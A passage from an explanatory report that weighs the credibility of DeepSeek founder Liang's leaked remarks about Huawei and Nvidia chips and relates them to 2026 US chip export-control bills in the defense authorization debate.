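
But parts of his account made the investment less attractive. He told investors that he might not manage to spend 20 billion yuan on cards in 2026, and that more money would hardly speed up data labelling. If he had only wanted their cash, he would have been wiser to promise that it would solve both problems. If, as Liu reported, Liang had mostly chosen his investors before the call, he also had less reason to win them over, though he would be looking for more money within weeks.

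Liang's praise of Huawei calls for a different kind of caution, because he had reason to be generous about the 950 supernode, which was not yet on the market, and about how soon the software would be ready. The state's AI fund, which Fortune describes as one of the vehicles for Beijing's AI ambitions, was joining the funding round. Liang had also attended Xi Jinping's meeting with technology executives in February 2025, where, CSIS reports, Huawei's founder was newly optimistic about China's chip industry. DeepSeek also depended on Huawei for an allocation of scarce cards.

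Liang also had a financial reason to express confidence in Huawei. The investors asked more about Chinese chips than about anything else, presumably because they feared that American rules could strand their money. His confidence would have reassured them whether or not any official was listening.

Liang's less flattering remarks about Huawei are more credible because neither national policy nor his partnership with the company gave him a reason to make them. He said that Huawei could not make enough chips, that its cards would stop being useful in three years, and that DeepSeek's next deliveries were nearly all from Nvidia. These remarks support Hashim's reading more than the headlines about replacing Nvidia. Liang's motives for the remark about noncompliant cards are less clear, since a hint that DeepSeek had another source of chips would have reassured investors but could also have created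 legal trouble.

### Congress and the defense bill

The main American debate on chip controls in the second half of 2026 was about the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill to which members of Congress often attach other measures. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) announced a coalition letter on 17 June asking Congress to include several chip provisions. Supporters of each provision could have cited the transcript that appeared five weeks later.

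| Bill | What it would do | Liang's most relevant remark |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress a review of advanced chip exports, as for arms sales | DeepSeek buys as many cards as it can at a reasonable price |
| Chip Security Act | Require checks on where advanced chips are | DeepSeek can buy noncompliant cards |
| Remote Access Security Act | Restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips through cloud services | DeepSeek built all its own clusters |
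| MATCH Act | Restrict equipment for making advanced chips | Huawei cannot make enough cards |

The remark about clusters suggests that the remote-access bill would affect Moonshot more than DeepSeek, provided that DeepSeek's clusters are in China.

Hashim is the only writer known to have connected the leak to these bills. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told him that the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act could protect America's advantage in compute. But Congress had taken up the subject before the transcript appeared. A week earlier, several sources expected the Senate's version of the defense bill to include the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts, according to *Tech* (2026), posted by the Office of Senator Banks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three with bipartisan support.

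Nobody in Congress appears to have quoted the leaked remarks by early December. This may be because Moolenaar's quotation from 2024 makes much the same point in one sentence and comes from a published interview, whereas DeepSeek has never confirmed the transcript. Nvidia and Huawei are not known to have commented on the leak.

Three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, asked House leaders in a letter to keep the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts in the final text, but the White House opposed the bills, Semafor reported. In November, Jensen Huang suddenly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) suggested that his exit could harden American policy while lawmakers were debating the bill. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, less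 than two weeks after he resigned. When he testified to the Senate about smuggling on 3 December, lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval for stricter controls, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).
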